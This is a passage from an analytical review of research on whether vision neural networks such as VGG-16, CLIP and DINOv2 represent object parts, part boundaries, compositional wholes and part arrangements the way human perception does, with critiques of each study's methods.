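Their main network was a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet's categories. In Experiment 11A, they gave it three images: a whole shape, the same shape with a natural cut and the same shape with an unnatural cut. For each layer, they put all the activations for an image into one long vector and measured the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between vectors. If d_n is the distance from the whole shape to the naturally cut one, and d_u the distance to the unnaturally cut one, then

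part processing index = (d_u − d_n) / (d_u + d_n)

If d_u = 10 and d_n = 8, the index is 2/18, or about 0.11. A positive value means that the natural cut changes the activations less, as in human perception. The index lies between −1 and 1, and doubling every activation does not change it, so it allows comparisons between layers of very different sizes.

VGG-16 has five blocks of convolutional layers, followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. The index became positive in the intermediate layers, then turned negative around the fourth or fifth block. In the later layers, the naturally cut shape was therefore further from the whole than the unnaturally cut one, the opposite of what happens in people. A copy of the network with random weights showed no such decline, so Jacob and colleagues attribute the negative values to training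 on object categories.

They do not explain why training would have this effect. Perhaps the later layers respond strongly to the corners where two pieces of a shape meet. A natural cut destroys those corners, while an unnatural cut goes through a piece with a plain outline and leaves them intact. Another of their experiments, which used large shapes made of small ones, fits this idea. People notice a change to the large shape more easily, but the later layers of the trained network responded more to a change in the small ones.

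The cut test has a serious weakness: all three images show the same shape, so the outcome could depend on that shape. It doesn't depend on one network or one formula, because Jacob and colleagues found similar results with a second VGG-16 trained from a different random start and with other measures of distance.

The size of the human effect is also uncertain. Jacob and colleagues calculated the human index from search slopes, which were almost flat because people found the gaps so easily. For the bar and oval, with a gap present, the slope was 2.5 milliseconds per item for natural cuts and 0.2 for unnatural ones. The index is calculated from the reciprocals of these slopes, 0.4 and 5, and comes to 0.85. For the irregular shape, the slopes were 1.2 and 1.6, which give an index of −0.14, even though people were again slower to respond when the cut was natural. The search times are therefore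 more reliable evidence of the effect's direction than the slopes are of its size.

### Predicting whole shapes from their parts

A gap adds new edges to a shape, and a network might respond to those edges for reasons unrelated to parts. Experiment 11B avoids this problem by using shapes without gaps. It started with seven objects that could each be divided in a natural or an unnatural way. The researchers recombined the natural parts into a set of 49 objects and the unnatural parts into another set of 49. Both sets include the seven original objects.

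For each set, the researchers tried to predict the distance between two whole objects from their parts. If one object consists of parts A and B and the other of C and D, the model is

distance = s(A, C) + s(B, D) + o(A, D) + o(B, C) + w(A, B) + w(C, D) + k

The s terms compare parts in the same position, the o terms compare parts in opposite positions, the w terms relate the two parts within one object, and k is a constant. Seven parts form 21 pairs, so there are 21 values for each kind of term, plus the constant, or 64 in all. The researchers chose the values that best fitted 492 distances from each set.

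They then looked only at the 21 distances between the seven original objects. These distances are the same whichever way the objects are divided, so any difference in how well the two models predict them must come from the choice of parts. The natural part advantage is the correlation between predicted and actual distances for the natural parts, minus the same correlation for the unnatural parts.

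In people, natural parts predict the perceived distances between objects better than unnatural parts do. The human data come from *Object attributes combine additively in visual search* (Pramod and Arun, 2016). Pramod and Arun found that a sum of separate contributions, including differences in contour and internal details, accurately explained how dissimilar two objects looked. The contribution from contours depended on how the objects divided into parts.

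VGG-16 showed little or no natural part advantage in most layers. An advantage appeared briefly in the fifth convolutional block and the fully connected layers, but the untrained network followed a similar pattern, so it is poor evidence that training produced human-like parts. The advantage also doesn't support the cut test's results, which were similar to people's in the intermediate layers, where natural parts had little advantage, but had turned negative by the layers where the advantage appeared.

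Seven objects is also a small sample. If the 21 distances were independent, a correlation of 0.8 between them and the predictions would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.56 to 0.92. A modest advantage for either kind of part could therefore disappear with different objects.

### Five networks and three objections

Jacob and colleagues repeated their experiments on AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. None of the five trained networks showed the human pattern for object parts. They shared some other effects with people, though, so the method can detect similarities.

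| Effect in people | Untrained VGG-16 | Trained networks with the effect |
|---|---|---|
| An object looks more like its left-right mirror image than its upside-down one | no | 5 of 5 |
| The difference between two lengths depends on their relative sizes (Weber's law) | no | 5 of 5 |
| Upside-down eyes and mouth stand out more in an upright face than in an inverted one | no | 1 of 5 |
| A partly hidden shape resembles the complete shape | no | 0 of 5 |
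| Line drawings differ more if they suggest different solid shapes | no | 0 of 5 |
| Large shapes stand out more than the small shapes that form them | yes | 0 of 5 |
| Natural cuts and natural parts have a special status | no | 0 of 5 |

One objection is that the shapes are artificial, while the networks learned from photographs. Jacob and colleagues reply that the same is true of people, who respond sensibly to such displays, often without having seen anything like them. This is a good reply if the question is whether networks can model human vision. The results for Weber's law support it, since plain bars are as artificial as a bar attached to an oval, and all five networks treated their lengths much as people do. But the reply is less helpful for deciding whether a network divides photographed horses into heads and legs, because a network could represent the parts of familiar animals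 without having a general way to divide an unfamiliar outline.

The result also depends on which layer is tested. Jacob and colleagues counted an effect as present only if it appeared in the last fully connected layer, because the network uses that layer to classify the image. But people seem to divide objects into parts early in visual processing, so the middle of a network may be a better place to look for the effect. In VGG-16's intermediate layers, the cut test did give the same result as in people. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that effects which appear in some layers and then disappear may reflect intermediate computations that the network needs.

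But counting an effect that appears in any single layer would be too lenient. The study examined 37 sets of activations from VGG-16, and an index that varied for reasons unrelated to parts would probably be positive in some of them. A fairer test would choose the layers in advance, or use some shapes to choose a layer and other shapes to test it.

The third objection matters most for current models. All five networks, the newest from 2015, are feedforward classifiers: information passes through them once, in a single direction, and they were trained on category labels. Jacob and colleagues limit their conclusions to networks of this kind.

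### Whether newer networks would pass

No one seems to have published a repeat of the cut test on DINOv2, DINOv3 or CLIP, though images for one are available. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2024) provides images for testing networks on 30 findings from psychology, including a set based on the cut test. Each shape in this set is made of two pieces that touch at a single point. The pieces are either familiar shapes, such as circles and triangles, or irregular blobs. A natural split moves the two pieces apart, while an unnatural split cuts through one and leaves the other attached. Biscione and colleagues tested 15 networks on nine of the 30 findings, but did not include the cut test.

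These images would avoid relying on a single shape, but they introduce another problem. Separating pieces that touch at only one point creates almost no new edge, while cutting through a piece creates two new edges. A network that responded only to the amount of edge in an image would therefore respond to the natural split more as it does to the whole shape, and would appear to pass the test without representing parts. The human experiments avoided this by giving both gaps the same length. For a vision transformer, researchers would also need to shift each shape across the patch grid, since a thin gap might fall inside one patch or along the border between two.

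Results for other effects suggest that newer networks might do better. None of Jacob and colleagues' five networks treated partly hidden shapes as people do, but Biscione and colleagues found evidence that networks treat a partly hidden shape like the complete one. They reported the layer with the largest effect in each network, a more lenient standard, and warn that some of their human-like results break down under closer analysis. But the more lenient standard can't explain the whole difference, because VGG-16's index for hidden shapes was negative in every layer in Jacob and colleagues' tests.

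*Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks* (2024) found that DINOv2 and CLIP also process simple geometric shapes in a more human-like way than a ResNet trained on ImageNet. DINOv2 generally came closer to human behaviour than CLIP. Both models differ from the ResNet in design, size, training data and training task, and the study could not separate the effects of these differences. The findings are a reason to repeat the cut test on DINOv2, but they provide no basis for predicting the result.

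### Convexity and the side that counts as the object

The closest recent evidence concerns figure-ground organisation, the assignment of one side of a boundary to an object (the figure) and the other to its background (the ground). The minima rule depends on this assignment, as the drawing that can be seen as a goblet or two faces illustrates, so a network must represent which side is the object to follow the rule.

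People tend to see the convex side of a boundary as the figure. This preference is relevant to parts because cutting a shape at its concavities usually leaves pieces that are more convex than the whole. Cutting the peanut curve at its waist, for example, leaves two lobes that bulge outward almost everywhere. A network that favours convex regions might therefore favour the lobes as units, though not necessarily.

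Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, looked for the preference in a vision transformer trained as a masked autoencoder, which learns to restore hidden patches of an image. They found the direction along which the network's activations varied most. In 1,495 photographs with labelled objects, patches on objects mostly fell towards one end of this direction and patches on the background towards the other. When they showed the network drawings in which a convex region met a concave one, such as half a face beside a vase, the convex region fell towards the object end. Adding a margin around one drawing reversed the assignment, which Li and colleagues say also happens in people. They used only a handful of drawings, so the results show that the preference can occur but not how consistent it is.

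A much larger study, *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), tested 25 models, including CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. The researchers trained a linear probe on every layer of each model to tell object patches from background patches in photographs, leaving out patches that contained both. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a patch's activations. The best probe correctly classified 98.2% of patches in new photographs, and the probe for the larger DINOv3 model correctly classified 97.4%. Probes on untrained models did much worse.

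The researchers then applied the same probes, without further training, to images in which random textures or colours replaced the original surfaces. Several models did as well on these as on the photographs, so their figure-ground information doesn't depend on familiar textures. Many probes were almost perfect on random shapes surrounded by background, although the shapes had dents as well as bulges.

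The researchers tested convexity alone by dividing each image with a single curved line, v = ku² + c, with k between 1 and 3. They varied the line's position and orientation so that the convex region filled either 20–30% or 70–80% of the image. Simple rules based on size or closeness to the centre therefore did poorly. Most models clearly favoured the convex side, though less strongly than they favoured surrounded shapes. Probes trained directly on these images did much better, so the models contain more information about convexity than they use to separate objects from backgrounds.

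Figure-ground information was usually clearest in the middle layers, and in some models it weakened in later ones. This supports the objection that Jacob and colleagues, who based their conclusion on the last layer, could have missed a property that the network represents earlier. But some later layers showed a stronger preference for convexity than the layers that worked best on photographs.

None of these images can test part cuts, because the line has at most one boundary point and nothing to join it to. The line's curvature has the same sign everywhere and is strongest at the tip, where its size is 2k. If the convex side is the object, the curvature is positive and the minima rule gives no boundary points. If the concave side is the object, the rule gives only the tip. The study also made no direct comparison with people, so it does not show whether the strength of the preference is human-like.

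*Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (Arnold and Gröbner, 2026) comes slightly closer to testing part boundaries. Arnold and Gröbner made 10,000 images of darts, which are triangles with a notch cut into one side. They hid the patches covering the notch and had BEiT, a vision transformer trained to predict hidden patches, fill them in. BEiT usually completed the triangle. Its activations didn't clearly favour the triangle or the notch until the last layer, but one attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel) in the first layer weakly pushed the prediction towards the triangle. When Arnold and Gröbner reduced that head's output to 30% of normal, BEiT's predictions shifted towards restoring the notch.

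The minima rule places a part boundary at the inner corner of the notch, so a model that filled in visible notches would lose the evidence it needed to find parts. Because the notch was hidden, the result shows what BEiT predicts when evidence is missing and reveals little about how it represents a visible concavity. The dart also has only one concave corner. A cut from there could run to the opposite tip or to either long side, so knowing how BEiT represents the corner would not show where, if anywhere, it divides the dart.

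## Whether the whole is represented through its parts

A network could detect a horse's head and body, and even divide the horse where people do, but still represent the whole horse in some other way. Suppose its vector for an animal contains one number for the head, one for the body and one that is high only for a few familiar combinations of the two. The first two numbers are part detectors, but the third depends on the whole animal, and no general rule for combining heads with bodies would predict it.

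A network is compositional if its representations of an object's parts, together with the way they combine, determine its representation of the whole. The network in this example has part detectors but is not compositional. Another network could be compositional because its vector for a horse is always the sum of a head vector and a body vector, even if both involve hundreds of neurons and no single neuron detects either part.

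### Adding up the parts

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, turned this definition into a measurement. Let f(x) be the network's vector for an object x that consists of two parts, x_a and x_b. The representation is compositional if

f(x) = f(x_a) ∗ f(x_b)

for every such object, where ∗ is a fixed rule for combining two vectors, such as addition. For objects with more parts, the rule applies repeatedly, following a tree that the researcher supplies. It might first join the eyes and nose into a head, and then the head and body into a horse.

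Trained networks rarely satisfy this equation exactly, so Andreas measures how close they come. The researcher chooses a rule for combining part vectors and a measure of distance. An optimisation procedure then searches for one vector per part that brings the combined vectors as close as possible to the network's own vectors for the whole objects. The average remaining distance is the tree reconstruction error.

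For example, suppose the rule is addition, the vector for a head is (1, 0) and the vector for a body is (0, 2). Their sum is (1, 2). If the network's vector for the whole animal is (1.1, 1.9), the error is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. With only one animal, this error would be uninformative, because we could remove it by changing the part vectors to (1.1, 0) and (0, 1.9). It becomes informative when the same parts recur in different wholes.

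Suppose there is also a second head, (3, 0), and a second body, (0, 4), and that the network's vectors for the other three combinations are exactly the sums of their part vectors: (1, 4), (3, 2) and (3, 4). The average error over the four animals is 0.035. No other choice of part vectors can lower it, because for any part vectors, adding the sums for the first and last animals and subtracting the other two gives zero. The same calculation on the network's vectors gives (0.1, −0.1).

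The result depends on the rule used to combine the parts' vectors. Plain addition gives the same vector whether the head is in front of the body or underneath it. A rule that first multiplies each part's vector by a matrix for its position could give different vectors for the two arrangements. But researchers have to limit how flexible the rule is before they measure anything. Andreas proves that if every object has a unique description, some rule always brings the error to zero, because it can simply list the correct vector for each combination.

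### Fragments that add up as well as parts

A low error does not show that a network represents objects through human parts, because other fragments may add up to the whole just as well. Using more fragments can also lower the error, since each one adds a vector to adjust. If every image had a fragment of its own, the error would be zero.

In *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning*, Sylvain, Petrini and Hjelm (2019) calculated the error for attributes that annotators had assigned to images, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and divided it by the error for a control set of attributes assigned at random. A ratio well below 1 means that the annotators' attributes explain the network's vectors better than random ones do.

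Sylvain and colleagues compared this ratio with how accurately small convolutional networks recognised categories missing from their training images, given only a list of each category's attributes. Networks with lower ratios were more accurate, with correlations of −0.90 for the birds in CUB, −0.60 for a set of animal photographs and −0.30 for scenes. But networks that detected parts better also tended to be more accurate. The researchers trained a linear probe for each of CUB's 15 bird parts, and the probes' average F1 score correlated with accuracy at 0.73, although not for networks trained to reconstruct images. We therefore cannot tell from these correlations whether compositionality helped beyond the detection of parts.

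Random attributes are also a weak control because they carry no information about the image. Almost any real property, such as whether the bird is on water, would do better. A stricter control would use fragments that recur as often as the human parts but cross their boundaries. The natural part advantage compares parts with such fragments, and it was small in most layers of VGG-16.

A study of image fragments that are not object parts shows why a strict control is necessary. In *Exploring Compositionality in Vision Transformers using Wavelet Representations*, Purushottamdas, Nayak and colleagues (2025) split each image into a blurred copy and three images of fine horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. Adding the four together pixel by pixel restores the original exactly. They ran each of the four through a vision transformer, combined the resulting vectors and passed the combination to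 the network's own classifier.

| Vector given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original image | 79.2% |
| Plain sum of the four vectors | 13% |
| Sum with four learned weights | 77.5% |

Purushottamdas and colleagues take the last result as evidence that the network's final layer is compositional. The rule is not too flexible, since the same four weights apply to every image. But the weight for the blurred copy was 2.02, while the other three lay between −0.18 and 0.43. The combined vector is therefore mostly the vector for a slightly blurred photograph, which a transformer can probably recognise without help. A researcher who had tested only heads and bodies, and found that they recombined this well, could easily have concluded that the network uses human parts.

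### Parts and objects in context

The definition assumes that a part contributes the same vector to every whole. Vicarious' *Toward Learning a Compositional Visual Representation* (2017) describes an early test of a similar assumption, for objects in a scene instead of parts of an object. Stone, Wang and colleagues, who had published the work earlier that year, gave the network VGG a picture of an airliner beside a coffee mug and set all the activations outside the airliner's region to zero. They then erased the mug from the picture and ran the network again. The activations in the airliner's region differed between the two runs, so the mug affected how the network represented the airliner. These activations also shifted as the mug moved closer.

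Some change is unavoidable in a convolutional network, because filters near the edge of the airliner receive input from an area that includes the mug. The researchers at Vicarious reduced this change by training networks with an extra penalty, the squared difference between the two sets of activations. On photographs of medium and large objects from 20 categories, these networks relied less on the surroundings and classified more accurately. The researchers note that the penalty could also apply to parts, but they used it only for whole objects.

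Some dependence on the surroundings may be useful when representing parts. A patch of black fur could belong to a cat's tail or its leg, and the rest of the cat helps to show which. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this context matters in models where CLIP's image encoder passes its patch vectors to a language decoder, the network that produces text.

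Their test, object part identification, used 2,840 labelled part regions from 567 photographs of people and six kinds of animal. For each patch in a region, such as a cat's tail, they applied the decoder's final output step to the patch's vector, which ranks every word in the vocabulary from most to least likely output. If the word "tail" has rank r in a vocabulary of V words, the patch scores 1 − log r / log V. With 32,000 words, first place scores 1, tenth place 0.78 and hundredth place 0.56. The region's score is the highest score among its patches.

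The three main models averaged about 0.8 or more, or roughly eighth place. This is a good result for words such as "muzzle" and "hoof", but the test is lenient. The right word has to rank high on only one patch in each region, and the score doesn't drop if "tail" ranks just as high on the cat's ear.

Takishita and colleagues then blocked attention between the part's patches and the rest of the image. Blocking it only in the decoder lowered the scores slightly, so the decoder mostly uses information already in CLIP's vectors. Blocking it in both networks lowered the scores a lot, although a person's leg remained fairly easy to identify. When attention was blocked only in CLIP, the largest model recovered most of that loss and the two smaller ones recovered less, so the decoder can repair poor patch vectors by using the other patches.

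In CLIP, then, the vector for a patch on a cat's tail already includes information from the rest of the cat. This complicates any test that takes part vectors from an image of the whole animal, since that extra information could make them add up to the vector for the whole very accurately. Andreas's measure avoids the problem by requiring a part to have the same vector in every whole that contains it.

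### From parts to wholes

Tracing the connections inside a network can show directly whether it computes a whole from its parts. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues traced a car-detecting unit in InceptionV1 to units in the previous layer that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights favour windows towards the top of the area the car unit covers and wheels towards the bottom, so the unit combines parts in a particular arrangement.

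This is better evidence than finding a wheel detector and a car detector separately, because the weights connect the two. It also gives more detail about position than the freight car circuit built from sparse autoencoder features, which averaged each feature over the image. But it concerns only one unit, chosen because it was easy to understand. It shows that training can build a representation of a whole from its parts, but not how often this happens.

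A network that fails to represent a whole through its parts may be unable to find the parts, or unable to combine them. Levi and van der Wilk (2025), in *SynDaCaTE*, separated these two steps with images in which lines form characters. Because a program drew the images, they knew the exact position, size and angle of every line.

Levi and van der Wilk studied capsule networks, in which small groups of neurons are meant to represent a part or an object together with its position and orientation. An early version, CapsNet, needed many more training images than an ordinary convolutional network to classify the characters. To find out why, they trained another network to locate the lines and gave its internal activations to both models in place of the images. Both then learned from far fewer examples and performed about equally well. CapsNet's main difficulty was therefore in finding the parts.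 Once given the parts, it combined them no better than the ordinary network, although it was designed for this purpose.

In another test, models received the lines of one to three characters in random order and had to identify the type and position of each character. An attention-based network, like a vision transformer, had less than a tenth of the error of any other model when it had at least two layers. With one layer it lost this advantage, and doubling its width made little difference.

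These results suggest that nothing in the design of a vision transformer prevents it from inferring wholes from parts. They don't show that DINOv2 or CLIP does so with photographs. The lines were the only evidence about which character was present, so the network had to use them. In a photograph of a horse, a network could also use the coat, the outline and the grass.

In a small behavioural study, *Examining the Role of Parts in Object Recognition for Artificial Neural Networks*, Fogel compared people and networks on 50 objects, each built from four geons, the simple volumes of Biederman's theory. Seven networks learned to recognise the objects from many viewpoints, and 55 people did a similar task. The test images were missing one, two or three geons. The five versions of AlexNet gradually became less accurate as more geons were missing, much as people did, though people did better on the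 harder images.

This similarity is weak evidence that the networks used geons. Any system that relies on evidence from all over an object will lose accuracy gradually as more of the object disappears, even if it uses only short pieces of outline. A better test would also remove fragments of the same size that cut across the geons. If the networks relied on geons as units, losing half of each of two geons should affect them differently from losing one whole geon.

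### Whether patches belong to the same object

To represent a whole object, a vision transformer has to connect the patches that belong together. Psychologists call this object binding. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested for it by training a probe that takes the vectors of two patches, x and y, and estimates the probability that they lie on the same object:

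P(same) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

Training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the number b, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The formula multiplies numbers from one patch by numbers from the other. This helps if, for example, the network marks patches on one horse with +1 and patches on another with −1. The product is then +1 for two patches on the same horse and −1 for patches on different horses. The sum is 2 or −2 for the same horse and 0 for different ones, so no single threshold on the sum separates the two cases.

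With DINOv2-Large, the probe was right for 90.2% of pairs, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". A transformer trained on ImageNet labels reached 84.2%, CLIP 82.9% and a masked autoencoder 76.3%, so binding depends on how a network was trained. The probe also did better than one that compared the classes of the two patches, which suggests that DINOv2 distinguishes objects of the same kind to some extent. In a test picture with three red cars and a red boat, the middle layers separated the individual cars, while later layers increasingly grouped them.

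To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues took the component of each patch's vector that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of an image. A score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2. Replacing part of the component with the average for the correct object raised the score slightly. The researchers acknowledge that these results do not establish that binding improves performance, partly because the component may also contain other information.

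The high accuracy also hides large differences between pairs. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, trained similar probes and examined pairs of patches on the same object at different distances d. The probability that the probe gave to "same object" followed the curve

P(same) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

where a, λ and c are fitted numbers. For an early layer of DINOv3, λ was about 5.5 patches, so the part of the signal that depends on distance halved roughly every 3.8 patches. The probability fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. For distant patches of one object, in other words, the probe leaned slightly towards "different objects". If a horse fills most of a photograph, its head and tail may be only weakly connected in this sense. CLIP showed a similar decline.

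The part of the signal that does not fade with distance seems to depend on the kind of object more than on the individual object. The probes were 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. Simply comparing the similarity of the patches' vectors gave a gap of only about 5 or 6 points.

Singal also tested pairs of patches with one on a part, such as a handle, and the other on the whole object, such as a mug. The probe grouped these as often as it grouped two patches within the whole. The binding signal therefore connects the handle to the mug but does not mark the boundary between them.

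This does not show that the network lacks such a boundary. Both studies trained their probes on whole-object labels, which count a handle and its mug as the same object, so training would have taught the probes to ignore any difference between them. A probe trained to detect whether two patches belong to the same part could give a different result. The test would need to compare pairs the same distance apart, because patches within a part tend to be close together and the probe could otherwise score well from distance alone.

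A network could bind objects perfectly without representing their parts. If every patch on a horse carried the same tag, the tags would show which patches belong to the horse but would not distinguish its head from its legs. Representing parts as well as wholes requires at least two levels of grouping, so that two patches on the same leg share both a leg group and a horse group, while a patch on the head shares only the horse group with them.

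### Networks designed to hold a tree

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop capsules, proposed a design with several such levels in 2021 and called it GLOM. *Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies* (Modi and Rawat, 2026) describes GLOM as giving every location in the image a column of vectors, one for each level of the tree. Neighbouring levels repeatedly adjust to each other. Locations that belong to the same part should end up with nearly identical vectors at the level for parts, forming what Hinton called an island of agreement. At the next level up, these islands merge into larger ones.

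Suppose the vectors for the left eye, the right eye and the hair are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) at one level, and all three are (0.6, 0.8) at the level above. The eyes are then grouped together at the lower level, separate from the hair, and all three are grouped into a head at the higher level. A person could read the tree by checking which vectors match. The tree could differ between images because the islands of matching vectors form anew for each one.

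Modi and Rawat built a network based on this idea and trained it on photographs of faces. The network labels every pixel at five levels. They defined the tree themselves, starting with 11 labels at the finest level and merging them step by step.

| Level | Number of labels | Label for a pixel on the left eyebrow | Accuracy on one example face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | left eyebrow | 91.9% |
| 2 | 7 | eyebrows | 90.0% |
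| 3 | 5 | upper face | 91.6% |
| 4 | 3 | face | 96.9% |
| 5 | 2 | face | 98.2% |

The network learned this tree from its labels rather than discovering it. Because each coarse label follows from the finest one, a network without any hierarchy could learn the 11 finest labels and look up the rest in a table. For this face, the table would have raised accuracy at the second level from 90.0% to at least 91.9%, because every pixel with the correct finest label would also get the correct coarser one. The difference also means that the network gave at least 1.9% of the pixels labels that contradict the tree, such as "left eyebrow" at the first level and something other than "eyebrows" at the second.

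One part of the training, in which neighbouring levels adjust to each other, uses no labels, so it could in principle find groups that nobody specified. But Modi and Rawat report that this process settles even when the vectors at both levels are entirely random, so agreement between levels is not evidence that the network has found real parts. They leave their main quantitative results to a later paper. They based an earlier model on the assumption that the layers of an ordinary transformer already encode a part-whole tree. They report that this assumption was wrong, but give no measurements.

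In *Light Cones for Vision*, Kartik and Shah (2026) tried to find a hierarchy without training on labels for its levels. Their model represents each object with three vectors, one for the whole, one for its parts and one for their subparts. The vectors share a position in space but differ along an extra dimension that represents the level. The model measures distance with the geometry that physicists use for space and time, so the relation between a whole and its parts runs in only one direction.

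The model assigned points to the correct level 48% to 66% of the time on three sets of artificial data, compared with 33% for random guessing among three levels. But about 67% of the points were subparts, so labelling every point as a subpart would have scored at least as well. The researchers also made points sparse for wholes and dense for subparts, and their model uses density to tell the levels apart. Its inputs were flat collections of points rather than photographs, always with exactly three levels. Kartik and Shah consider a test on natural part labels, such as those in PartImageNet, essential for finding out whether the method works beyond this kind of artificial data.

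## Whether networks notice how parts are arranged

A network can group all the patches of a cup into one object, and contain a handle detector, without representing where the handle is. It could confuse the cup with the pail in Biederman's example, which has the same two parts arranged differently.

Parts can also move without changing how they relate to each other. Suppose the body of a cup fills a square from 0 to 10 in both directions, and a round knob sits beside it, centred at (11, 8). Moving the knob to (8, 11) puts it above the body. Moving it to (11, 3.8) instead leaves it beside the body, but lower. Both moves cover about 4.2 units and change about the same number of pixels, but only the first changes the relation between the knob and the body. A system that represents relations should respond more strongly to the first move, while one that records only positions should respond about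 equally to both.

An object's position in a picture is easy to mistake for its relation to another object. *Discarded or Unreachable* (2026) gives an example from What's Up, a set of photographs for testing whether models such as CLIP can tell left from right. In each photograph, a small object is beside a chair, an armchair or a table, and the furniture is always in the middle of the frame. A probe can therefore learn whether the object is left or right of the furniture from the object's position in the frame alone, so its success is not evidence that the model represents how the two are arranged. Similarly, if a cup is always centred and upright, a probe could learn which side of the cup the handle is on from the handle's position in the frame.

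### Convolutional networks trained on labels

Most of the evidence that networks are insensitive to the relations between parts comes from convolutional classifiers. These studies most often use AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, which all date from 2015 or earlier.

Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues (2023), in *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning to Classify Objects*, tested whether learning to classify objects produces sensitivity to the relations between their parts. It might, if those relations are a good guide to what an object is. The researchers deformed objects in controlled ways and compared human behaviour with the internal activations of convolutional networks. The number of relations that changed best predicted people's responses, while the networks were equally sensitive to all the changes. If the cup followed the same pattern, people would treat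 the knob's move to the top as the bigger change, and the networks would respond equally to both moves.

These networks are therefore not blind to arrangement, since moving a part does change their activations. They just give relations no special weight.

Malhotra and colleagues then changed the training data so that only relations predicted an object's category. Even this did not make the networks more sensitive to relations in general. A network might learn the particular relations its task requires and still treat changes to other relations like any other change. The researchers suggest that people differ because they infer the object in front of them from the image on the retina, and interpret a changed relation as a change to that object. The results fit this account, but they are stronger evidence about what classification training fails to produce than about how people become sensitive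 to relations.

A network's activations can change while its answer stays the same. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested the answers. They took six silhouettes that VGG-19 already recognised, including a camel, a hammer and a violin, and rearranged the parts of each to destroy its overall shape while keeping most of the local edges. For five of the six, the correct label was still among VGG-19's five most likely answers. Ten people who saw each image for one second correctly named only 23% of the scrambled objects.

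The researchers also made the opposite change, keeping the overall shape but giving the outline a fine sawtooth edge. This time VGG-19's top five labels did not include the right one for any of the six objects, while another ten people named 92% of the objects.

Six images are a small sample, and the scrambling test is somewhat unfair to the network. VGG-19 has to choose from 1,000 categories, none of which is "pieces of a camel", so "camel" may still be its best available answer. People could describe what they saw, and one called the scrambled violin pieces of a broken guitar. The network also gave the right label, on average, 2.3 times as high a probability when the parts were in place as when they were scrambled. But removing the sawtooth edge raised the right label's probability 59-fold, so for these silhouettes the fine shape of the outline mattered far more than the arrangement of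 the parts.

### Teaching a network a relation

Networks might neglect relations because nothing in ImageNet requires them to use relations. In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023) therefore gave networks tasks that do require it. They took AlexNet and ResNet-50, both already trained on ImageNet, and trained all their layers further on simple displays. In separate tasks, the networks had to decide whether two outlines had the same shape, whether a red dot lay inside a closed outline, and whether the polygon with a red dot had more sides than the polygon without one. The researchers then changed the shapes but kept the rule for each task.

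| Relation | Change in the new images | AlexNet, trained kind | AlexNet, new kind | ResNet-50, trained kind | ResNet-50, new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different shape | rectangles instead of irregular blobs | 82.2 | 50 | 56.0 | 50 |
| Dot inside or outside | much larger closed outline | 74.0 | 57 | 99.8 | 60 |
| More or fewer sides | 6 to 10 sides instead of 3 to 5 | 99.7 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

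The scores are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give 50. People learned the rules from 150 examples with feedback, and their accuracy on the new images did not differ significantly from their accuracy at the end of training. Only six people did each of the first two tasks, and 12 did the third. One of the 12 learned the training images well but, like the networks, did poorly on the new ones.

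A network could score 100% on the polygon task without learning the rule by relying on corner angles. The training images contained only triangles, squares and pentagons, so a dot near a pentagon's 108-degree corner always meant "more" and a dot near a triangle's 60-degree corner always meant "fewer". A few extra rules would cover the squares. None of these rules would help with hexagons and octagons, whose corners have other angles. The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation.

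These experiments tested relations between separate items in a display. They show how hard it was for two convolutional networks to learn a relation in a way that carried over to new shapes, but they don't directly test how either network represents the parts of one object.

### Sensitivity to shape without sensitivity to arrangement

Networks of the same generation do resemble people in some judgments of shape. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) gave three convolutional networks drawings of 61 common objects. The networks named 80% to 90% of the coloured drawings correctly. Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points without colour, and by about another 30 when only a silhouette remained. People also found the silhouettes much harder, but did better than the networks.

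A second experiment used nine invented shapes. Three were tall, three square and three wide, and each group had one spiky, one smooth and one blocky shape. People judge two such shapes to be alike if both are spiky, both smooth or both blocky, even when their proportions and most of their pixels differ. The upper layers of the networks grouped them the same way. For 36 invented letters in six fonts, the networks accounted for all the variation in human similarity judgments that a model could be expected to explain. Kubilius and colleagues also report that the networks were sensitive to the properties that define Biederman's geons, such as whether an edge is straight or curved.

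These findings are compatible with the scrambling results. Spikes, curved edges and the style of a font are visible in a short piece of outline, so a network could match human judgments of them without representing how the pieces fit together. Baker and colleagues found a pattern that fits this idea when they tested VGG-19 on 40 ordinary silhouettes. The right label was in the network's top five for 13 of 20 artefacts but only 7 of 20 animals. They suggest that many artefacts have a distinctive local piece, such as the curve of a French horn, while animals differ more in their proportions. Comparisons of size may be an exception to the general weakness, since all five trained networks that Jacob and colleagues tested represented relative length much as people do.

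### The same pieces in two arrangements

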